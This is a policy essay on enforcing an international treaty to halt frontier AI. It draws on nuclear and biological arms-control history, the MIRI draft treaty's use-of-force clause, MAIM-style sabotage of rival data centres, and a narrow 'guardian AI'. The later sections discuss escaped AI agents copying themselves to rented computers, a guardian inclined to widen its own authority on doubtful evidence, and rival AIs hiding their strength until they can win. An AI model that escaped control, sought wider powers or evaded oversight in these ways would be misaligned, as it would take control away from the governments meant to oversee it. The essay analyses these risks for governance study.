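The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. It ran much of the programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed medicines and vaccines.

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which gave other governments an early warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. American officials publicly raised the outbreak in March 1980, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain.

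Even then, Britain and the United States mostly pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private. They were negotiating with him on nuclear arms and the future of Germany, and didn't want to weaken him. British and American experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. No government had ever taken a formal complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia then agreed to further visits, but they lapsed within a few years, and it never let the visitors into its military laboratories.

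Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969 but hid its nuclear programme from inspectors. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the country put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its main nuclear site about twice a year and reported nothing wrong, because they checked only the buildings and material that Iraq had declared. Foreign intelligence services knew that Iraq was buying suspicious equipment, but they missed its main enrichment method.

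Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed the inspectors. So other states enforced the rules, but only after defeating Iraq in a war fought over Kuwait rather than the NPT.

Iraq also shows the danger of acting on poor evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, largely because they believed that Iraq still had forbidden weapons, but it had no stockpiles of them. A state could make a similar mistake if it attacked a suspected AI project and the building turned out to be an ordinary data centre.

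### Breaches that everyone knew about

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the following year they demanded access to two more sites. North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994. It negotiated instead, because a war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to North Korean artillery fire. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

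Other governments had known about the danger for 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, but they had no response that was strong enough to work and whose consequences they would accept. The Security Council imposed sanctions within days of the test, but they didn't stop the programme. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Violations by a great power are even harder to punish. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and Russia denied it. The United States tried diplomacy and sanctions, but the only major penalty available to it was to end the treaty it was trying to enforce. It withdrew in 2019, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either.

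### Why South Africa and Libya gave up their weapons

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. It hadn't joined the NPT when it built them, so it wasn't breaking the treaty. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and international pressure led South Africa to abandon the test, but it went on building bombs in secret.

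F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's nuclear weapons programme after he became president in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and his government wanted to end the country's isolation as it negotiated an end to apartheid. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed in 1993 that it had built nuclear bombs. Inspectors then compared its production records with the remaining nuclear material.

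Libya was an NPT member when it began buying enrichment equipment in the 1990s from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network. In March 2003 Libya opened secret talks with the two governments, hoping to end its isolation and the sanctions against it. That October, officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up the nuclear weapons programme. The United States shipped the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee.

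In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

Outside pressure helped in both cases, but each government had also concluded that it would be better off without the weapons. A government close to building superintelligence would be less likely to reach that conclusion and would find it harder to prove that it had disarmed, because inspectors can't count hidden copies of a model the way they can weigh uranium.

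### The nuclear regime in 2026

The NPT is stronger than it looks from these cases. Nearly every country has joined, and in the treaty's first 50 years North Korea was the only member to announce that it was leaving. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than many experts feared in the 1960s.

Iran has put the system under more strain. In June 2025 Israel attacked its nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but made the rest of the programme harder to monitor. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

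The great powers now do less to limit their own weapons. New START held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) describes American efforts to bring Russia back into compliance. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no successor had entered into force by December.

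The nuclear regime still restrains most countries without nuclear weapons, and the great powers do much of the enforcement. It has been less successful at getting the great powers to restrain themselves, which a treaty on frontier AI would have to do first.

### Why cheating on AI could pay more

North Korea's bombs help protect its government, but they haven't enabled it to dominate its neighbours. Superintelligence might be worth much more to a violator. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and argues that the first country to build it might gain a "strategic monopoly" that lasts for years or indefinitely. If that is right, the violator could ignore sanctions imposed afterwards.

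A simple model shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose other states have a chance *p* of stopping a secret project, in which case the violator pays a penalty *L*. If nobody stops the project, there is a chance *q* that its builders lose control of the AI, at a cost *D*. Otherwise they gain *G*. Compared with obeying the treaty, cheating pays on average if:

(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *D*] > *p* × *L*

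For a government that sees no danger of losing control, *q* is zero. If its gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 50 per cent chance of being stopped is enough to remove the advantage of cheating. If the gain is 20 times the penalty, the chance must be about 95 per cent.

Suppose the government believes that losing control would be nine times as bad as success would be good, and puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent. Cheating then has no expected benefit, even if nobody would ever find out. Persuading a government that the danger is real could therefore deter cheating more than adding many more inspectors would.

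The model leaves out what the rival is doing. A government that thinks its rival is about to succeed may expect to be dominated if it obeys the treaty, and so may accept a much higher risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Inspections therefore have to catch violations and also reassure compliant governments that their rivals are complying.

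The countries best placed to cheat would also be the main enforcers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI team's draft treaty, gives a government accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's council can then demand extra monitoring, require the government to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection.

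The earlier version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* used majority voting. Majority voting would make a violation harder to deny, but the other members would still need some way to stop it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular uses of AI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes that "non-kinetic" technologies, which don't work through physical force, have at best had informal cooperative arrangements. A compute treaty partly avoids this problem because it limits chips and data centres, which governments can count and, if necessary, destroy. The problem remains for the treaty's ban on research, which has no such physical target.

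### What Article XII would allow

Article XII of the MIRI draft, "Protective Actions", allows governments to respond to a serious breach. If a government has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to, it may take necessary and proportionate action to stop them. It may act against states that never joined as well as against members. Its options include sabotaging a project by hacking, seizing chips, and attacking data centres with military force.

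Several conditions limit this power:

- Except in an emergency, governments must try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- They may not use the threat of AI as a pretext for changing a regime, taking resources or annexing territory.
- They must publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that explains the purpose and targets of the action and the conditions for ending it.
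- They must stop once the treaty's authorities certify that the forbidden work has ended, or once the threat is otherwise gone.

Members also promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The council reviews each action and can respond if it was unnecessary or excessive. But a government doesn't need the council's approval before it attacks, and on a council that works by consensus, an attacker with a seat could block any later criticism.

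The MIRI team says similar treaties often leave the threat of force unstated. It prefers to state it, because a clear threat deters better and written conditions make abuse harder. As precedents it cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the strikes on Iran, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and that the United States and Israel reportedly built. In each case, powerful states acted against a country without nuclear weapons.

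Article XII also stretches the law of self-defence. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Governments disagree about how far the right covers an attack that hasn't happened yet, and training an AI isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Treaty members could consent to a wider rule among themselves, but a country that never joined would not have agreed to it.

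The draft tries to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. A government that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with the NPT's three. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other countries may still use Article XII against it. A government that planned to break the limits would be unlikely to wait a year and surrender its chips first, so this rule mainly gives other countries an earlier and clearer reason to act.

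The team mentions stronger options that it leaves out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently disable the chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could put the most important data centres in third countries. These options seem more useful against a great power than Article XII, because shutting down chips is less likely to start a war than bombing them. But each country would have to give its rival the power to disable an important part of its economy, and would worry about false alarms, blackmail and hackers.

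### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. Since every country expects this, none should try.

They argue that rivals would have two reasons to intervene. The leading country can dominate the others if it controls its AI, and it endangers everybody if it loses control. A rival could begin by spying on the project. It might then bribe an employee to corrupt the training data, or hack the system so that chips fail more often. The next steps would be an open cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply and, if that failed, a missile strike. The last step would be wider attacks, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

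The leading country would struggle to protect its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that those above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They conclude that MAIM already describes the situation between the major AI powers.

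A serious weakness is that nobody has agreed what would trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, and the same data centre can run a chatbot or train a much stronger model. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, examines what the proposal would need in order to meet the usual conditions for deterrence, including clear thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. That may happen entirely inside a company's computers, so rivals might notice it too late.

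Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states have to make their thresholds clear. They want governments to explain in advance which steps they would take and to allow inspections, so that rivals don't attack data centres that only serve customers. They also suggest that an AI could inspect a site and report only whether anyone there was building a forbidden system, though they call this idea speculative. With agreed thresholds and inspections, MAIM would start to resemble a treaty, even though it was meant to work without one.

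Critics also worry that blowing up a data centre could lead to escalation. The government attacked may not see it as limited arms control, particularly if the attack kills its researchers or happens during a crisis over Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They say they are not calling for attacks but analysing incentives that already exist, as strategists did with nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would probably kill fewer people than missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some cyberattacks partly because these leave few visible signs, and a government that mistakes an attack for a technical fault won't know that it is being warned to stop.

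The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect because nuclear states threaten to retaliate if somebody uses a weapon, whereas MAIM requires them to attack while somebody is still building one. Great powers have been reluctant to do that. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. This suggests a government might threaten sabotage and then decide to live with a stronger rival.

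Sabotage may only delay a project. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran later enriched more uranium than before. An AI developer can keep backup copies of its model and move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will postpone superintelligence until countries can develop it slowly under joint supervision.

Both designs assume that a treaty needs a threat of force behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty without one, and the MIRI team wrote one into its draft. A treaty could supply the clear thresholds that MAIM lacks, and the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to respect them.

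If the guardian can block nuclear launches, a country could bomb its rival's data centre with less fear of nuclear retaliation. That would make the threat of enforcement more credible, but also make it easier to attack a rival on weak evidence.

### Lewis's doubts and the fear of losing control

In a CEPA article of August 2026, James Lewis says that people who call for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are out of touch with political reality. He thinks governments would first need to see the same danger and agree that it requires action. American and Soviet leaders did so because they remembered the Second World War and had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. Lewis sees no comparable agreement about AI. He says Russia's thinking is unclear and China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing development.

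He also expects the negotiations to go badly. Each additional participant makes agreement harder, and Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join the United States and China. China might take part mainly to slow American progress. According to Lewis, China was careful in earlier talks on conventional arms to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

Limits on biological weapons are also hard to enforce because the equipment for making them has innocent uses. Negotiators once considered restricting breweries. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 based on satellite images and soil samples. He describes the suspected weapons as biological, although American officials said at the time that they suspected a chemical used to make nerve gas. The case shows that a government can act on a mistaken reading of a dual-use site.

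Some of this is too pessimistic. Fluegel saw an opening for the Biological Weapons Convention in Trump's 2025 speech, and an analysis published by Pacific Forum argues that the United States and China increasingly need to cooperate on the biological risks of openly available AI. But an opportunity to talk doesn't satisfy Lewis's conditions. His doubts also apply to the guardian AI, since governments that won't accept limits on biological uses of AI are unlikely to give an AI access to their laboratories.

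His argument is less decisive against a treaty on frontier AI, because governments could support such a treaty out of a different fear. A government may think it can control a biological weapon and use it only against enemies, but it may be among the first victims if it loses control of a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that one country's loss of control endangers every other country. They note that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, without trusting either. After the Soviet collapse, it also paid to secure weapons and nuclear material in Russia.

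The MIRI team likewise thinks that leaders would accept a halt if they understood the danger. Its two-member council would also meet Lewis's condition that few governments take part. But the argument depends on what leaders believe. A government that trusts its own engineers may fear a rival's AI much more than its own, and would then want the treaty to bind everyone else.

Better safety research could also weaken the shared fear. In the example above, a government that put the chance of losing control at 10 per cent had nothing to gain on average from an undetected project. If its engineers cut that chance to 5 per cent, its average gain would be half the full prize. Progress in making AI safe is one of the MIRI team's conditions for ending the halt, but until governments agree to end it together, that progress would give each of them a stronger reason to cheat.

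## What happens if the treaty fails and the guardian remains

If governments fail to enforce the treaty, the guardian AI will still have authority to stop biological and nuclear attacks, but it will have no authority over the AI that somebody is now building. Turchin and colleagues include a similar arrangement in their list of ways to make AI safe worldwide. In it, a "reactive" first AI limits the danger from other AIs but doesn't prevent people from building them. How much danger the guardian can limit depends on how the treaty failed.

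The four cases below assume a strict mandate. The guardian may stop a biological or nuclear attack, but it may not use what it learns for anything else or share it with anyone.

### An open breach

Suppose a government openly leaves the treaty and starts training a much larger model in a data centre that everyone knows about. The guardian sees little that other governments can't. It is still allowed to block pathogens and nuclear missiles, but it must not stop the training, or stop other governments from sabotaging the data centre or bombing it with conventional weapons.

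Treaty designers try to slow this kind of exit by requiring notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI team's draft, proposes 12 months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four, because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about that long to build. Finke is considering a member that leaves because an outsider is catching up, and the outsider would first have to build a data centre. A member that already has one and ignores the notice period can start frontier AI work the same day.

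If one country breaks the treaty, others may follow. Finke estimates the American lead over China at around seven months, so if China broke the treaty, the United States would have a strong reason to resume training well before that lead ran out. The guardian blocks only biological and nuclear threats, so it would have to allow the race.

The guardian would also block one desperate way of stopping a dangerous AI. Turchin and colleagues describe nuclear strikes on AI research centres, and high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulses could destroy unshielded electronics. They think a strike on AI centres is extremely unlikely unless people believe an AI uprising has begun. They also warn that the pulses could cause mass starvation and would probably only delay AI. Most people would want the guardian to prevent such an attack, but it would do so even if the government that ordered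 the attack was right that nothing else could stop the AI.

### A hidden project

A secret project could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that after investigators had traced all the chips they could, on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but can't rule it out. On the MIRI team's assumptions about speed, 100,000 chips could take about four months to complete a training run 1,000 times larger than the treaty's main cap.

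The guardian might find a secret underwater data centre before the inspectors do. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that an underwater site could host training on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions that make it a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives. Investigators would be most likely to notice the site during construction, because few firms make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. Underwater microphones might help find a finished site, and a guardian that had to follow missile submarines would need many of them, so it might well detect the data centre too.

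Under a strict mandate, the guardian could not disclose a hidden AI project that it discovered. It could block a pathogen that the AI designed, but until then it would have to let the AI grow more capable, and the government running the project could keep denying that the project existed.

The guardian's silence can do harm even when nobody is cheating. The MIRI team warns that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the United States wrongly suspected China of running such a project, the guardian might have good evidence that the suspected site was an ordinary factory. But it couldn't share that evidence, and the treaty might end over a false suspicion.

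### A collapse in a crisis

Suppose the United States and China go to war over Taiwan. Both expel the inspectors and use their data centres to train military AI as fast as they can. The guardian sees both countries preparing their forces. It may stop a nuclear launch, if it has the means, but it must let the conventional war and the AI race continue.

Keeping such a war from going nuclear could save hundreds of millions of lives. It might also make the war more likely, since governments that no longer feared nuclear escalation would have less reason to avoid fighting.

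A war would remove much of the incentive to comply with the treaty. Finke assumes that great powers would face few material penalties for breaking an AI treaty, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation matters most to a country that expects to keep trading with the others, and countries at war expect much less trade.

The guardian might not survive the crisis either. Each side could remove the guardian's sensors and locks on the day it expelled the inspectors, or attack the guardian before it could interfere.

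### AI agents that no state sent

No government ordered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which, as VOA reports, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models took part.

The MIRI draft mainly limits training, so AI agents that are already trained can do serious harm without violating the treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A guardian with a strict mandate might observe the attack but would have to let it happen, because it involves no pathogen or nuclear weapon.

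If the same agents broke into a company that makes DNA, the guardian could act, but its mandate would have to specify when. The break-in might be enough, or the guardian might have to wait until the agents ordered something dangerous. Waiting fits the narrow mandate better but leaves less time to act. If the agents broke into nuclear command systems, waiting for a launch order would be reckless, so the mandate would probably have to treat the break-in as a nuclear threat.

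Escaped agents could also copy themselves to rented computers and begin forbidden training. Governments would then have nobody to punish for the violation, and would have to find and shut down the machines. A state caught running a secret project could claim that its agents had escaped. The guardian's records might show who had given the instructions, but under a strict mandate nobody else would see them.

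### Four instructions for the guardian

The guardian's designers could tell it to do nothing about rival AI, warn people, defend itself, or take up a *fallback mandate*. A fallback mandate is wider authority that takes effect only under a stated condition, such as the collapse of the treaty.

| Instruction | Open breach | Hidden project | Collapse in a crisis | Agents nobody sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
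| Do nothing | Governments already know | The project may finish unnoticed | The race continues | People depend on the company to notice |
| Warn humans | Adds little | May reveal the project in time | Each side may distrust the warning | Speeds up the response and may show who is responsible |
| Defend itself | Helps only if the new AI attacks it | The same | May keep the guardian working for longer | Keeps the agents out of its own systems |
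| Fallback mandate | The guardian may stop the training | The guardian may stop it, once someone declares a failure | The guardian must overrule states at war | The guardian may shut the agents down |

There are two arguments for having the guardian do nothing when it finds an illegal data centre. First, governments would let it into laboratories and weapons stores only if it promised to keep secret everything it saw there except biological and nuclear threats. If it reported a data centre, they would wonder what else it might report, and some would shut it out. Second, the rule is simple enough for outsiders to check. But the guardian would have to stay silent even if it knew a catastrophe was coming, to keep its access to places where it might prevent a different one.

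A warning about a hidden project would usually be worth that drawback, because people may have no other way to learn of it. But under Article XII of the MIRI draft, governments may sabotage or bomb a project on "credible evidence", and a report from an AI that watches most of the world might well count. A guardian with no weapons could then cause an air strike by misreading a satellite picture. Designers could reduce this danger by having the guardian provide evidence that people can check, such as a location and shipping records, instead of a verdict.

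They would also have to decide who receives the warning. The accused government could hide the chips if it alone were warned, and warning only its rivals would make the guardian a spy for them. Warning every member at once seems fairest, although the accused government would still have up to 24 hours to empty the building before it had to admit inspectors.

A self-defence clause protects the guardian more than it protects everyone else. Even if the clause is narrow enough not to widen the guardian's mandate, it helps only against an AI that attacks the guardian, and a cautious rival AI would not attack until it was strong enough to win.

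### Who would declare that the treaty had failed

A fallback mandate would keep the guardian's role narrow while the treaty works and widen it if the treaty collapses, which appears to offer the best of both arrangements. Like the rest of the split, this mandate is a reconstruction, and it has little precedent. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none specifies when the whole treaty would be void. They mainly cover how one country may leave.

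Finke asks nearly the opposite question, when governments could safely relax limits on AI, but the two questions share a difficulty. A good condition has to describe the real danger and be easy to verify, and these aims usually conflict. For example, nobody could verify the condition "Somebody will build an AI that can defeat the guardian within a month", although it describes the right danger. A condition such as "Inspectors have been unable to enter a registered data centre for 72 hours" is easy to verify, but a snowstorm could keep inspectors out when there is no danger.

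The guardian could decide fastest whether the treaty has failed, but it would then be deciding whether to increase its own power. If its goal is to prevent plagues, wider authority would help, so it would have a reason to treat doubtful evidence as a sign of failure. The council in the MIRI draft could decide instead, but the United States or China could veto a declaration of failure. A majority vote would remove the veto, but few great powers would accept one that let other countries turn a machine against them.

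Governments could appoint a panel of experts. Finke warns that the panel may weigh the dangers differently from the governments, and that governments would see this as a loss of sovereignty. The experts may also disagree with each other. Turchin and colleagues note that nobody has settled what would count as a credible alarm about AI, and that agreement may be impossible.

A more promising design combines an automatic trigger with a later decision by people. If inspectors lost access to a large data centre, the guardian could pause training there for ten days, after which its authority would lapse unless the panel confirmed a breach. If a snowstorm had kept the inspectors out, the owner would lose up to ten days of training. This design needs an AI that reliably gives up its authority when the limit is reached, even if it judges that the danger remains.

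The condition must also distinguish a failed treaty from one that governments have chosen to end. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets the members end a treaty at any time if they all agree. If they did so because researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely, a guardian that treated every ending as a collapse would forbid the safe development that the treaty was meant to allow time for.

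### Faking a failure, or causing one

Some governments would want the guardian to take over. A country that was losing the AI race might prefer a machine that stopped everyone to a treaty that its rival could leave at any time. To draw the guardian in, that country could forge purchase records, feed false data to the guardian's sensors, or run harmless work on a large cluster so that the cluster's power use looked like forbidden training.

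The fallback could also cause the treaty to fail. If one major power's withdrawal were enough to activate it, any major power could use the threat of withdrawing in unrelated negotiations, for instance by offering to stay in the treaty if its rival lifted sanctions.

The leading country would have the opposite incentive. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet a formal condition, whatever its purpose, and that others may try to keep restrictions in place after they are no longer needed. With a fallback mandate, the leader would try to keep a real breach just short of the trigger, perhaps by letting inspectors into the building every 71 hours but showing them very little.

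A broader condition is harder to evade but easier to fake. Negotiators could require two independent kinds of evidence, such as power records and a human witness. That would make forgery harder, but it would also delay the response to a real breach and wouldn't prevent a government from causing a failure on purpose.

### Whether states would relax

People sometimes take less care when they have insurance, and governments might do the same with a guardian. Inspectors are expensive and intrusive, so a parliament might cut their budget if it believed the guardian would catch whatever they missed. A president might avoid confronting a cheating rival and leave the problem to the guardian.

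Unlike an ordinary insurance payout, the fallback might be unwelcome to the governments it protects. Once the guardian takes over, they lose control of AI, perhaps for good, and that prospect could make them work harder to save the treaty. The country leading in AI would lose the most, so it would have the strongest reason to keep the treaty alive, while a country far behind would lose little and might stop trying. No government has ever had a fallback like this, so there is no direct evidence about whether it would do more to strengthen or weaken efforts to save the treaty.

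### Powers held in reserve

A treaty can collapse in a day, so the guardian couldn't wait until then to build the means to stop rival AI. It would need them from the beginning, including access to data centres, tools for disabling chips, robots or weapons to use if a data centre's owner resisted, and enough intelligence to outmatch any AI that somebody might train. A narrow guardian with a fallback would therefore have the same capabilities as a wide guardian and differ only in its instructions.

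This removes much of the benefit of a narrow mandate. Rivals would have to plan for everything the guardian could do, and anyone who stole it would gain all of its capabilities. The makers would have to be as sure of its obedience as if they had given it a wide mandate from the start. They would also have less chance to learn from experience, because the guardian would first use its most dangerous powers during a crisis.

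People could withhold the powers from the guardian until the treaty failed. For example, governments might install remote switches in one another's data centres and give the guardian the codes only after declaring that the treaty had failed. But anyone who could give the guardian the codes could also use them, so the guardian would add only speed and perhaps a willingness to act when politicians were too frightened to.

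Letting an AI decide by itself to disable another country's data centre would also be hard to reconcile with the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent says Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

The guardian could ask a person to approve each action, and there should be time for that when a training run takes weeks. But approval may become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody clearly defines which decisions humans must make.

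### A guardian that falls behind

Even a guardian with all these powers may not keep them for long. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* considers how a country might use AI short of superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage and then prevent others from building dangerous systems. He expects this advantage to be temporary, lasting perhaps no more than a year. He doesn't derive the figure, but a simple calculation shows how a frozen guardian's lead might shrink.

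Suppose, for illustration, that the guardian was trained with 1,000 times the compute the treaty's cap allows, and that nobody improves it afterwards. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model trained at the cap would match the guardian after about 6.3 years, since 3^6.3 is roughly 1,000. If a ban on research slowed progress to a tenth of that rate, matching the guardian would take about 63 years.

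A secret project that used 100 times the compute allowed by the cap would catch up sooner. It would start only a factor of ten behind the guardian and match it in about two years, or 21 years with the research ban. A single discovery could close most of that tenfold gap. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

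The guardian would lose its lead fastest if the treaty collapsed. A government with 100,000 H100s could match the guardian's training in about four months, even with no improvement in algorithms. Matching it wouldn't necessarily let a rival defeat the guardian, which would also have sensors, equipment and experience. But the rival could choose when to attack and would need to find only one weakness.

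The guardian might not know that it had fallen behind. Turchin notes that a country can hold a decisive advantage without realising it, because its rivals keep their capabilities vague. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, two years before it tested one. He concludes that a country would need very invasive surveillance to be sure of its lead. A guardian with a strict mandate is less likely to be sure of its own lead, since it has no authority to investigate rival AI.

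Alternatively, the guardian could keep improving, as Neyman wants in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which suggests that it could earn the resources to do so by taking part in the world economy. If protection were split between a treaty and a guardian, this would make the guardian's one-time exemption from the compute cap permanent. Other countries would have to accept that the guardian was getting stronger while their own AIs were not.

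Governments could instead replace the guardian every few years, after jointly inspecting each new version. This would keep people in control of how strong it gets, and it would work well enough while the treaty held. But once governments stopped cooperating, nobody could approve the next version, so the guardian would stop improving while rival AIs, no longer limited by the treaty, could become stronger.

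### Comparing the risks with invented numbers

A simple model brings these considerations together. All the numbers in it are invented, and they serve only to show how the parts interact. Let *f* be the chance that the treaty fails in a given year, *q* the chance that a failure leads to catastrophe, and *n* the yearly chance that a fault in the narrow guardian causes one. The yearly risk under the split is then:

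*f* × *q* + *n*

Let *w* be the yearly risk with a wide guardian, including the risk from its own faults and from any threats it fails to stop. If the yearly risk is *r*, the risk over 30 years is 1 − (1 − *r*)³⁰.

If *f* = 4 per cent, *q* = 25 per cent, *n* = 0.2 per cent and *w* = 1 per cent, the split has a yearly risk of 1.2 per cent, against 1 per cent for the wide guardian. The table gives the 30-year risks for both arrangements and for three variations on the split.

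| Case | Yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wide guardian | 1.0% | about 26% |
| The split | 1.2% | about 30% |
| The split with a fallback that cuts *q* to 10% but raises *n* to 0.5% | 0.9% | about 24% |
| The same fallback, if states relax and *f* rises to 7% | 1.2% | about 30% |
| The split, if *q* doubles to 50% after 15 years | 1.2%, then 2.2% | about 40% |

With these numbers, most of the split's risk comes from the treaty. Even a flawless narrow guardian would only reduce the split's risk to *f* × *q*, or 1 per cent, the same as the wide guardian's. The fallback helps until states relax, and then a moderate increase in treaty failures is enough to cancel the benefit. In the last row, the guardian falls behind, so a failed treaty becomes more dangerous over time.

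The model omits a good deal:

- It treats the guardian's faults as separate from the treaty's failures, although a war or a theft could cause both.
- It counts all catastrophes as equally bad. A pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity is terrible, but survivors could rebuild, whereas a wide guardian that went wrong might rule for ever. So might a rival superintelligence after the treaty had failed.
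- It assumes that both arrangements already exist. It leaves out the years before governments agree to either, and the chance that they never do.
- It says nothing about having no guardian at all, or about medicines and other benefits that people lose while AI development is restricted.

The result could reverse if the risk changed from year to year. A badly made wide guardian might be most dangerous soon after its makers switched it on, whereas one that behaved well for several years would probably be fairly safe. Suppose the wide guardian has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at the start and a 0.2 per cent chance in each later year. Over 30 years its total risk is about 15 per cent, half that of the split. Over the first five years, its risk is about 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the split. The two totals are equal after about ten and a half years, so somebody who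 expected to replace either arrangement within a decade would choose the split, but would choose the wide guardian if they expected to depend on it for a generation.
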